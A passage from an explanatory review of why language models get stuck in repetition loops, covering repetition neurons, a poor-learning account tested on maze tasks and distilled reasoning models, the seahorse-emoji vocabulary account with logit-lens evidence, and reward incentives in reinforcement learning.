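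The result shows that repeating a single word doesn't always make further repetition more likely, but a model can leave one loop without recovering. In one example, LLaMA-1 stopped repeating "poem" and began a passage on the United States in the 19th century, then repeated two sentences from that passage, about rapid growth and social change, over and over.

### Carrying a loop and starting one

Most of these experiments involve loops that already exist. Hiraoka and Inui, and Doan and colleagues, switched off parts of the network at the onset of a loop, when the text already contained something to copy. The Qwen team chose features by comparing the beginning of a loop with its end. If switching off a part stops a loop, that part was helping to sustain it, but something else may have started it.

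Amplifying repetition neurons or features starts loops in normal text, so their activity can be enough to cause one, but this doesn't show that spontaneous loops begin that way. When Qwen models switched unexpectedly into Chinese, the activation of the feature for Chinese had been rising over the preceding tokens, which makes it a possible cause of the switch. In *Qwen-Scope*'s example of a loop, the repetition feature's activation rose around the start of the loop, so we can't tell from the timing whether the rise came before the loop or after it.

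A rise in loops after an intervention is also weak evidence that the altered part specialises in repetition, because many kinds of disturbance cause loops. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) compares two methods that each switch off half of a model's connections to save computation. In all four models tested, 96% to 99% of answers to mathematics problems became repetitive with an existing method, compared with 2% to 7% with the paper's own method.

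Even the software for such experiments can cause loops. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper on a different behaviour, used code that lets researchers alter a model's internal activity as it runs. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 13% of conversations under this code, compared with less than 1% under the usual software with identical weights. Loops were equally common with and without the intended alteration, so comparing those two conditions was still fair, but comparing the altered model with its behaviour under the usual software would have been misleading.

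The case for one fixed loop circuit is even weaker. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons in Gemma 4 by their contribution to loops, and the rankings changed considerably from one loop to another, even for the same prompt. Editing a few neurons could still reduce repetition.

Copying heads and repetition features can explain why the next copy becomes more likely, but they require an earlier passage to copy and something that triggers a return to it. In Mahaut and Franzon's natural loops, the two shared heads peaked only after the second copy was complete, so something else must have helped produce that copy.

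## Poor learning as the cause: when the useful next step is too hard to predict

On the poor-learning account, a model goes back to what it has already written because it can't predict the next useful step. It gives more probability to something easier, such as restating the problem, and then faces the same difficult step again.

Pipis and colleagues proposed this account for reasoning models in December 2025, using real models and small artificial tasks. The current version of their paper, from October 2026, corrects a padding error in the artificial tasks, so some of its figures differ from the first version.

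### Small students and hard problems

Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They used greedy decoding and no repetition penalty.

| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
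| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and the OpenThinker3 students looped more than their teacher, QwQ-32B. Both patterns also appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Because QwQ-32B rarely loops, the students' looping must come from errors in how they learned from its text.

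Model size explains only part of the differences in the table. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are about the same size, but their looping rates are 4% and 37%. Duan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between looping and size in their own tests.

Models also loop more on harder problems. For each model, Pipis and colleagues compared the five problems it solved least often at temperature 0.8 with the five it solved most often. With greedy decoding, looping rates were far higher on the hard problems, for example 51% versus 13%.

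The two Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then repeated lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. This fits poorly with the idea that models loop when the useful next step is too hard to predict, since they had already done the hard part.

The Phi-4 pair also gives the survey's only before-and-after comparison for reinforcement learning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added, and its loop rate is nearly the same. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning roughly amounts to sampling several answers and training on the correct ones. On this view, the model learns from a better version of itself and can fail to learn the hard steps from that version too.

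The ordinary chat version of Phi-4 barely looped. Some other chat models did loop, but less than the reasoning models from the same families. Pipis and colleagues think that a loop needs both a hard step and an easy way back, and that reasoning text provides many easy ways back because it backtracks so often.

### How an easy step overtakes a hard one

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the useful next step 70% of the time and restates something earlier the other 30%. Restating is easy to learn because it works the same way in every proof, while the useful step depends on the problem. If the student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is right for this problem, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Restating still has 30%, so greedy decoding picks it.

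Pipis and colleagues prove a general version of this. There are n equally common kinds of situation. In situation i, the training text takes a hard step a_i with probability 1 − p and an easy step a_0 with probability p. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities q in all of them. Its average penalty in training is

−p ln q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) × Σ_i ln q_i

The penalty is lowest when q_0 = p and every q_i = (1 − p)/n, which are the overall frequencies of the steps. The easy step then has the highest probability whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.3, for example, this happens with three or more indistinguishable options.

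A learner like this has done as well as it can on the training objective. The teacher and the student both give the easy backward step a probability of 0.3, but greedy decoding would always move the proof forward with the teacher's probabilities and always go back with the student's.

The proposition covers a single choice. To produce a loop, the easy step must also lead the model back to the same choice. Pipis and colleagues call the resulting behaviour risk aversion, a term that here describes how the probabilities are distributed and doesn't imply a motive. In real text, a "step" is a short run of tokens, and the model can favour a familiar phrase over a useful one in the same way.

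Duan and colleagues also found that loops tend to begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse. They compared 50 looping answers with 50 normal ones and saw attention concentrate on high-uncertainty tokens just before the repetition started. Liquid AI counted the tokens that began loops in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model. "Alternatively" and "Wait" were both in the top five, and the company believes that such heavily trained words dominate when the model is uncertain. However, the most common token was "the", at 11%, which could begin almost any statement.

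### A maze with one difficult turn

Nobody knows the true probability of each step in a real proof, so Pipis and colleagues built a small maze task in which they could set the probabilities themselves. A start node leads to a junction, which splits into five branches of four nodes each. One branch ends at the goal. The network receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of all the connections, and has to write a walk from start to goal. The nodes have new random labels each time, so the network can't memorise the route.

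The only hard step is at the junction, where the network has to predict which branch reaches the goal several connections later. Everywhere else there is a single way forward, which the network can look up in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan found in 2024 that networks trained on a similar maze quickly learn the look-ups but still pick the correct branch no more often than chance.

At every node, the training walks in the new version move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. In a variant with exploration, the walk at the junction takes the right branch with probability 0.5, takes a wrong one with probability 0.2, and otherwise jumps back to the start. In both cases, a network that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

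Pipis and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with about 85 million parameters on two million walks. Its greedy accuracy was 5.48%, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. To score that far below chance, the network must often fail to complete any branch, which happens when it keeps jumping from the junction back to the start.

With branches of two nodes instead of four, the same network solved the maze almost perfectly. The shorter maze therefore made it possible to test size separately. Pipis and colleagues trained two smaller networks on the same kind of walks and counted how often each one jumped back from the junction under greedy decoding:

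| Network | Parameters | Jumps back per walk | Average probability of jumping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 85 million | 0 | 0.286 |
| 2 layers | 14.2 million | 10.35 | 0.356 |
| 1 layer | 7.1 million | 52.96 | 0.532 |

This is better evidence on size than the survey, because the training data was the same for all three. It also shows that the proposition understates the problem, since the small networks raised the probability of jumping back well above the theoretical 0.3. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks favour simple, frequent behaviour when they can't learn the rest, but they have not tested this.

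### Returning to the same mistake

A loop can also form where no choice is hard. In a second set of training walks, each walk takes one of the five branches at random every time it reaches the junction, and jumps back to the start whenever it reaches a wrong end. The ideal network gives each branch a probability of 0.2.

A trained network's probabilities are slightly off, so it might give one branch 0.21. These errors mostly persist from visit to visit. In 80.46% of consecutive visits to the junction, the same branch had the highest probability both times, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. With greedy decoding, the network therefore follows a wrong branch, returns to the start, and follows the same branch again. If the errors changed on each visit, it would try different branches and soon find the goal.

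Small changes to the training walks fixed this. Pipis and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the probability of every branch that a walk had already visited and distributed the difference among the unvisited ones. The resulting network reached the goal every time under greedy decoding without entering any branch twice.

In a third experiment, both problems occurred together. The maze had ten branches, and the training walks took the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. At first the network can't tell the branches apart. Once it has gone down a wrong branch and come back, that branch is recognisable as one of the four, and its correct probability is 0.125. The network has to divide the remaining 0.875 among the nine branches it still can't distinguish, about 0.097 each, so the branch that has just failed becomes the most likely choice.

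Under greedy decoding, the network visited its most frequent branch 16.89 times on average. A perfect learner would have needed one visit, because the right branch had by far the highest probability in the training data. A model could enter a correction loop in the same way, returning to a rejected answer because it can't identify any other candidate.

### How a loop hardens

In the maze, the chance of jumping back stays roughly constant or falls as the walk goes on, but the measurements of self-reinforcement showed that it rises in real models. Pipis and colleagues saw this rise in two looping answers from OpenThinker3-1.5B, where the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 once the final loop had started.

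They reproduced the rise by replacing 0.1% of the training walks with walks that went back and forth between the start and the junction forever. The trained network's probability of jumping back then increased with each visit and approached 1 in most walks. At a temperature of 0.2, in the maze without exploration, the average number of jumps back rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

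Pipis and colleagues call this a catalyst because it strengthens loops that have another cause. Adding looping examples to the version that favoured unvisited branches changed nothing, since that network never looped. They suggest that pretraining text contains a few long repetitions that have the same effect on language models. If so, poor learning would start the loop at a hard step, and a habit of repetition learned from the training text would sustain it.

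### One answer, two loops

One of the two looping answers contains both a correction loop and a verbatim loop. The problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B begins by correctly deriving that the last digit must be even and that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in the even positions.

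It then sets the last digit aside and calls it E. The last digit is in an even position, so the other three even-position digits should add up to 18 − E, but the model mistakenly keeps their total at 18. This implies that E is 0, which isn't one of the digits, and the model writes that this is a contradiction. It goes back, derives the 18 again, makes the same mistake and reaches the same contradiction. It does this about five more times.

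Eventually the model gets out of the loop by making a different mistake, and starts to look for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It finds all three sets and could now count them and move on to the next case, but it checks them again and ends up repeating the line "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" until the text is cut off.

Retraction didn't help in the first loop because it targeted the wrong part of the answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyses this mathematically. It treats an answer as a sequence of n steps and assumes that after each failure the model marks one step as wrong and becomes less likely to take it again. If the marks always fall in the second half, the probability of the first step never changes. When each wrong step in the first half leads to at least two others, the model can fail this way 2^(n/2) times, or 1,024 times for an argument of 20 steps.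 The student's answer looks similar, because the model flagged the impossible value of E at the end but not the faulty equation near the beginning.

### Letting the teacher take over

If this account is right, a better-trained model should get past the point where the student gets stuck. To test this, Pipis and colleagues cut off the student's answer there and let its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue. They ran each greedy continuation five times because even greedy output can vary slightly between runs.

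At the first contradiction, the teacher found the mistake and reached the correct answer in all five of its continuations. In its new continuations, the student looped two or three more times before finding the mistake, and later got stuck again.

They ran the same test on the same student's looping answer about pairs of letters. All five of the student's continuations looped. The teacher produced two different continuations, and neither looped. One reached the correct answer and the other overlooked a case.

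Pipis and colleagues also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 judge whether they made progress:

| Where the continuation started | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, start of the final loop | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Digits, first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Digits, start of the final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

These numbers are the closest link between the maze and real models. At the same point in the same text, the teacher assigns much more probability to useful steps than the student does.

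But in the greedy test at the digit problem's final loop, all of the teacher's continuations got stuck in the same loop as the student. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have failed to learn some steps in its own training, or that a context full of repeated mistakes may have led it to continue in the same way.

A larger test supports the second reason. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected looping answers from a small Qwen3 student and cut them off 200 tokens after the repetition began. When its teacher, Qwen3-8B, continued these answers with greedy decoding, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases. A teacher can often avoid a loop if it takes over before the loop has formed, but usually can't if it takes over later. Poor learning may therefore explain why students enter loops that their teachers avoid, but it's a much weaker explanation of why they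 stay in them.

### When the teacher approves of the loop

The students in the survey learned by imitating finished text. In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Yu and colleagues saw the share of looping answers rise from 16.8% to 48.4% during such training, even though it gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, including its loops.

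The cause is that the teacher tends to continue whatever is in the context. After 16 copies of a phrase, the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities had shrunk by a factor of 63. Training works by reducing that difference, so it has almost nothing to correct when the student keeps repeating a phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3 students of three sizes, with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode as the teacher. It tested the students on mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.6 and counted an answer as looping if it hit the length limit while repeating one line at least five times.

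| Model | Answers that hit the limit | Share of those that looped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (teacher) | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| 4B student | 28.4% | 8.4% |
| 1.7B student | 54.0% | 19.7% |
| 0.6B student | 62.7% | 27.6% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a loop rate of about 17% for the smallest student and 0.3% for the teacher, so the gap between students and teachers also appears without greedy decoding.

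However, most of the unfinished answers were not verbatim loops. Of those from the 0.6B student that could be checked, 24% contained the correct value, while 4% contained the answer to an unrelated problem. The correct value typically first appeared about a fifth of the way through, and the student kept writing. In these answers, the student had failed to learn to end its reasoning. The teacher provided little training signal for this step, because in a typical training answer that ran to the limit, its probability of ending the reasoning never rose above about one in ten million.

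### Temperature as a stopgap

Raising the temperature reduces looping in the survey and in the maze, but Pipis and colleagues say this works "on the surface", since it doesn't improve what the model has learned.

In the maze with exploration, the trained network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The network no longer got trapped at the junction, but it still couldn't distinguish the correct branch from the others, so it spent much of its time in wrong ones. Raising the temperature is a reasonable fix where every branch was meant to be equally likely, because the errors there were small and walks at high temperatures were about as long as they should be.

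The problem about letters suggests that real models can have the larger kind of error. When Pipis and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the number of student continuations that made progress rose from 1 to 8 out of 50, compared with 32 for the teacher at the same temperature. The researchers would prefer to make the training text easier to learn from, for example by finding the steps that a student predicts worst and adding short hints there, but they have not tried it.

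### From the maze to real models

Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that their maze is deliberately simple and corresponds only loosely to a real model's reasoning. A step in the maze is one token, chosen from at most ten branches. In a proof, the same step can be worded in many ways, so it's difficult to say which continuations count as that step or what their total probability is. The experiments with real models show that the teacher gives useful steps more probability, but not that the student has divided its probability among options it can't tell apart, which the proposition requires.

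The evidence from real answers is also narrow. The two detailed examples come from one student model, and another model judged the sampled continuations. The survey covers more models, but models from different families also learned from different text, and a student is usually much smaller than its teacher. Only the maze experiment separates these factors, because the experimenters controlled both the training walks and the size of the network.

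## The vocabulary as the cause: the seahorse emoji and answers with no token

In the maze and the competition problems, a correct next step existed, but the student model hadn't learned it. But a model asked for a seahorse emoji can't have learned the correct character, because none exists in Unicode. On the vocabulary account, the network builds an internal state for an answer it can't write. The last layer turns that state into an emoji that does exist, and the model has to continue from an obvious mistake.

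The AI researcher Theia Vogel set out this account in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (vgel.me, 2025). The essay opens with failed answers from GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The seahorse loop requires three errors. The model writes that the emoji exists, prints a different one, and then keeps trying instead of stating that there isn't one. The missing character explains only the second error. In one SeahorseBench answer, Mistral Small 3.2 made the first two errors but did not loop. It wrote that the emoji exists and printed a unicorn, but added in the same sentence that this was technically a unicorn, and in the next that Unicode has no dedicated seahorse.

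### Why models claim that the emoji exists

Vogel offers two possible reasons why models respond as if a seahorse emoji exists. They may have learned this from text by the many people who believe it does, or they may have inferred it independently from the many other sea animals in Unicode. The seahorse proposal that Unicode rejected in 2018 may also have added to the text that mentions the emoji.

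People's belief that a seahorse emoji once existed is a false memory, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026). The seahorse was never in Unicode's approved list or in the early Japanese sets, including SoftBank's from 1997 and NTT DoCoMo's from 1999. However, the researcher Matt Sephton found one among the zodiac animals in the manual of a 1988 Toshiba word processor. It replaced the dragon, which makes sense because the Japanese word for seahorse means "the dragon's lost child". Emojipedia hesitates to call it the source of the memory because so few people could have used the machine.

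Vogel does not choose between the two reasons, which lead to different predictions. If models picked up a human mistake, they should be wrong mainly about the seahorse and other emoji that people misremember. If they generalised from the emoji for other sea animals, they should be just as wrong about missing animal emoji that nobody remembers seeing.

### How a model writes an emoji

Computers store each emoji as a sequence of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that programmers usually write as two characters. These are the bytes of some emoji that models print in place of a seahorse:

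| Emoji | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Tropical fish | F0 9F 90 A0 |
| Dolphin | F0 9F 90 AC |
| Horse face | F0 9F 90 B4 |
| Unicorn | F0 9F A6 84 |

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A popular emoji may get its own token, while a rarer one takes two or more. Many animal emoji begin with the bytes F0 9F 90, so a vocabulary may well have one token for those three bytes and another for the last byte.

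The last byte then determines the animal. After F0 9F 90, there are 64 valid last bytes, and Unicode has assigned an emoji to each, from the rat to the chipmunk, with a few extras such as a pig's nose. None of them is a seahorse, so a model that has written those three bytes can only complete a valid character by producing a different emoji.

The phrase "no token" is slightly misleading as an explanation of the seahorse failure, which *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) attributes to the lack of a seahorse token in the vocabulary. Many real emoji also have no single token, and models write them from smaller pieces. If its vocabulary contains all the individual bytes, a model could even write an emoji that Unicode adds after its training, though it won't have learned which bytes to use. A seahorse emoji has no agreed byte sequence, so no training text could have taught one.

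Models can also write combinations that aren't standard emoji. In a SeahorseBench run, Kimi K2 printed a unicorn, a horse and an octopus, then a horse face joined to a male sign by an invisible character that Unicode uses to build some emoji.

### How the last layer picks a neighbour

By the last layer, the network has turned the context into a list of numbers, its internal state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called a vector. For each token, the last layer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product, is the token's logit.

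A small invented example shows what happens when the best match is missing. Suppose the state has just three numbers, for how strongly the answer should involve sea creatures, horses and emoji. (Real states have thousands of numbers, which rarely have such tidy meanings.) For a seahorse emoji the state is (3, 2, 2). Treating each emoji as one token, the scores are:

| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability | Probability if a seahorse emoji existed |
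|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 7 | | 0.826 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 0.644 | 0.112 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.237 | 0.041 |
| The word "ocean" | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.087 | 0.015 |
| Car emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.032 | 0.006 |

Without a seahorse token, the fish emoji has a probability of 0.644, though it would have been a poor second choice if the seahorse were available. Softmax makes the probabilities of the existing tokens add up to 1, so a poor match can look like a confident answer. Spicker compares the model to a translator who replaces an untranslatable word with the nearest English one and doesn't tell the reader.

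A dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so calling the winner the "closest" token, as people often do, isn't quite right. If the horse emoji's vector were (0, 2, 2), it would score 8, higher than even a real seahorse emoji. Which wrong emoji a model prints therefore depends on details of its training, so it is unsurprising that different models print different ones.

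### Reading the state before the last layer

Vogel's evidence comes from the logit lens, a way of looking at a network's unfinished work. Each layer adds something to the internal state:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state on reaching layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer adds. Normally the network computes logits only from the final state. The lens applies the same step to an earlier one, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

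logits at layer ℓ = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) × W_U

LayerNorm puts the state on a standard scale, and W_U is the table of token vectors. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, explains that the logit lens shows which tokens this state would make most likely if the model had to output one now.

*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, describes the usual progression. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, and later ones give words of roughly the right type. A fairly good guess appears somewhere in the middle, and the remaining layers refine it.

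For an emoji that exists, such as the fish, the late layers combine the ideas of "fish" and "emoji", and the last layer converts the result into the fish emoji's bytes. Vogel found the same kind of combination for the seahorse. In Spicker's summary, the late layers hold something like "seahorse + emoji", and the process fails only when the last layer has to turn it into tokens. An explanation reproduced by the blog Science Surf compares this to word2vec, an older method of representing words as vectors that can be added and subtracted to give meaningful results. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

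If this is right, the wrong emoji differs from an ordinary factual error. The model has combined the right ideas for what the user asked, but the output is wrong because Unicode has no emoji that matches them.

### How far the reading goes

The logit lens requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, and the companies behind GPT-5, Claude and Gemini don't publish theirs. Vogel could apply it only to an open model, Meta's Llama 3. It's reasonable to infer that the closed models in the most famous screenshots fail in the same way, because their output is similar and they also use a fixed vocabulary, but nobody outside the companies can check this with the logit lens.

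The lens also shows only what a state resembles, so it can't establish what caused the output. In course material from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, students propose other explanations for a lens reading and design experiments to tell them apart. One example explanation is that the reading is an artefact of how the text splits into tokens.

That alternative matters here because "seahorse" contains both "sea" and "horse". According to Know Your Meme, Hajonides van der Meulen proposed in a post of 7 September 2025 that ChatGPT splits the word in this way and that "sea" then steers it towards marine animals, often the tropical fish. In Vogel's account, the model represents the seahorse as a whole, and the last layer then picks something close to it. Both accounts predict fish and horses. Asking in Japanese could help to tell them apart. If the parts of the word matter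 most, the Japanese name, which contains a word for dragon, should produce more dragons and fewer horses.

Vogel's lens analysis only reads the model's internal state, and changing that state would be a more direct test. Just before the emoji, researchers could replace the part of the state that represents a seahorse with one that represents a fish and see whether the model prints a fish. They could also add the seahorse part in a context that calls for a different emoji. If the model then printed horses and sea animals, the case for Vogel's mechanism would be much stronger.

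The plus sign in "seahorse + emoji" may also be misleading if taken too literally. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that layers add to the state, but that this doesn't make the network linear in any very useful sense. The layers transform what they receive, so two ideas together can have an effect that you wouldn't predict from either alone. Treating changes as simple sums does work in some cases, according to the note.

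Such readings have another known weakness. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which compares the logit lens with a newer method, found that a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. This is less of a worry here because seahorses are too rare in text for it to easily explain a reading about them.

A model can also print the wrong emoji when the right one exists. In another SeahorseBench run, the small model Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that there is no seahorse emoji and suggested combining other emoji. It then printed squid emoji and labelled them "fish", though Unicode has several fish emoji. Some of the wrong emoji in seahorse answers may be the same kind of mistake.

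### Whether learning the fact is enough

Spicker argues that more factual training can't fix the problem, because the limitation is in the model's output, not its knowledge. On this view, models behave as if they can write anything they know about. Spicker proposes giving them either a list of their own tokens to consult or an output step that can report that no token fits.

This explanation gives too little weight to the model's false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Without that belief, a model has no reason to try to print one, so the emoji's absence from Unicode has no effect. Gemini answered correctly, though this may be partly because the question had become famous. According to heise online, both Gemini and Meta AI had information about Vogel's post.

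In later votes run by Opper, an AI vendor, some models still answered wrongly. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 voted that there is no seahorse emoji, while GPT-5 voted that there is and told users to search for it on their emoji keyboards. Kimi K2.5 had voted yes in other sessions. In another session, Grok 4.20 gave an invented code number for the emoji, while three other models answered correctly.

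In a third Opper session, all six votes were yes, including one from Claude Opus 4.5. In its explanation, Claude printed a squid emoji as the seahorse, then wrote "Wait, let me reconsider", identified the squid and concluded that there is probably no seahorse emoji. The model evidently had some access to the right answer, but printing the wrong emoji seems to have prompted it to give that answer. Asking a model for an example may therefore sometimes correct the false belief as well as expose it.

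Spicker's further claim that the gap leaves no trace the model could inspect may be too strong. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, another post on vgel.me, Vogel shows that an open model with 32 billion parameters can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal state. The model seems unable to at first, but its logits show a slight effect, which better prompts make much larger. Detecting an inserted concept isn't the same as noticing that no token fits one, but the result makes Spicker's flat denial hard to defend.

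During pretraining, though, a model has little chance to learn about this gap. Its last layer's output for "seahorse + emoji" enters its context only when the model generates text, either in use or in later training on its own answers.

### Rare words and under-trained tokens

If the problem is a mismatch between what a model can represent and what it can write, it should also occur outside emoji. Spicker suggests "ununderstandable", a correctly formed but very rare English word, as an example. Reddit users reported that models denied it was a word, gave it a slightly wrong meaning or used it awkwardly, though Spicker could not verify the reports.

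The comparison is weak because a model can spell "ununderstandable" from common pieces, so nothing prevents it from writing the word. One would expect the reported mistakes if the model had rarely seen those pieces together, and none of the mistakes are loops.

Under-trained tokens are almost the reverse of the seahorse problem, because the vocabulary contains the token but the model saw it too rarely in training to learn what to do with it. This can happen because developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo developed ways to find these tokens automatically from the model's weights and confirm them with prompts. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token known for causing strange answers.

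A simple check is to ask a model to repeat a token and nothing else. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes an exploration of DeepSeek's 128,000-token vocabulary using this method. The models sometimes treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

These are failures to read or copy a token, and they are not evidence that under-trained tokens cause endless repetition. An under-trained token could start a loop by producing nonsense that the model then copies, but this is speculation. It also would not explain the seahorse case, because the fish, horse and unicorn emoji in those answers are all common.

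### Why the next attempt is no better

Once the model outputs a wrong emoji, its context contains an obvious mistake. Van der Meulen proposes that the most probable continuation is then a correction, because training text often contains a statement followed by its correction. The model retracts the fish emoji, tries again and enters what he calls a "recursive failure loop".

Retracting the fish emoji does not make a seahorse emoji available. In the invented example above, ruling out the fish raises the probability of the horse from 0.237 to 0.665. The next attempt is just as wrong, and the model can correct that one too. If the model doesn't rule out the emoji it rejected, the earlier copy may make that emoji more likely to appear again, as with the dolphins that gpt-oss-20b kept proposing.

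The wording of the retraction also matters. In the SeahorseBench run with the joined horse, Kimi K2 followed its first correction with "The actual seahorse emoji is" and its second with "The real seahorse emoji is". Both phrases repeat the false claim that the emoji exists and leave an emoji as the natural next token. The model could have ended the loop at the start of either sentence by writing that there is no such emoji. It did so only after its fourth attempt, and then described a supposed seahorse sequence from 2023 before concluding again that no official one exists.

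This part of the explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading transcripts, and Van der Meulen supplied a flow chart rather than measurements. Researchers could test it fairly easily with an open model. They could write out a series of failed attempts, run the model on the text, and record after each attempt how likely the model is to deny that the emoji exists or to announce another attempt. A flat or falling chance of denial would support his account. If the chance rose steadily, most loops should end by themselves, as Kimi K2's did.

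It's also unclear where the habit of correcting comes from. Van der Meulen points to ordinary text, which has always contained corrections. Maini (2025), in *Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data*, uses the seahorse question to argue for a more recent source, the reasoning text in newer models' training data. Maini compares OpenAI models from June 2023 to August 2025 and attributes the newer ones' "thinking out loud", even without a separate reasoning mode, to that text. If Maini is right, older models would also have printed the wrong emoji but would have been less likely to try to correct it.

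## Training incentives as the cause: models taught to doubt but not to stop

Developers train reasoning models to check their work and change course because this helps on hard problems, but they seldom train the models to conclude that they can't find an answer. According to the incentives explanation, a model trained this way keeps retrying when it can't solve a problem, and the retries eventually become a loop.

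This account addresses correction loops more directly than most of the others, which mainly explain why wording repeats. In this account, retraction is a trained behaviour, and the question is why the model has not been trained equally well to end it.

### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Admitting failure earns 0, the same as looping until the length limit. Another attempt might earn 1, so the reward never favours giving up.

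In GRPO, a common version of this training, the model answers each problem several times. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. An answer that loops therefore gets the same advantage as a short answer that says the problem is too hard.

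If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, as Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying OPD*. This is most likely to happen on hard problems, where loops also tend to be most common.

The same arithmetic is also a reason to doubt the account. When a model solves a problem some of the time, its loops on that problem do get a negative advantage. *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (Labonne, 2026) notes that an answer that never reaches a conclusion can't earn a reward for being correct, which already discourages endless repetition. A reward for correct answers therefore shouldn't create loops, though it may fail to remove them.

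### Digit loops and sentence loops

The broadest comparison of model types comes from Duan and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to write LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops, with 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots). The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, route planning on a grid, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

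They counted repeated digits separately from repeated sentences. These are some of the results at a temperature of 0.6 for the downloadable models and at the default settings for the commercial ones:

| Model | Type | Digit loops | Sentence loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% |
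| Qwen3-8B-base | pretrained only | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ordinary chat | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ordinary chat | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | commercial | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | commercial | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Digit loops occurred in every type of model, so reasoning training can't be their main cause. Sentence loops were rare except in reasoning models, which fits the idea that training incentives cause them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped in about 5% of answers with thinking on and about 7% with it off, and almost all of these were digit loops.

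Some of the digit loops may not be failures. Duan and colleagues count any repeating run of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, but one example in their paper is a request for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. If a model uses one token per digit, they would count that correct answer as a loop.

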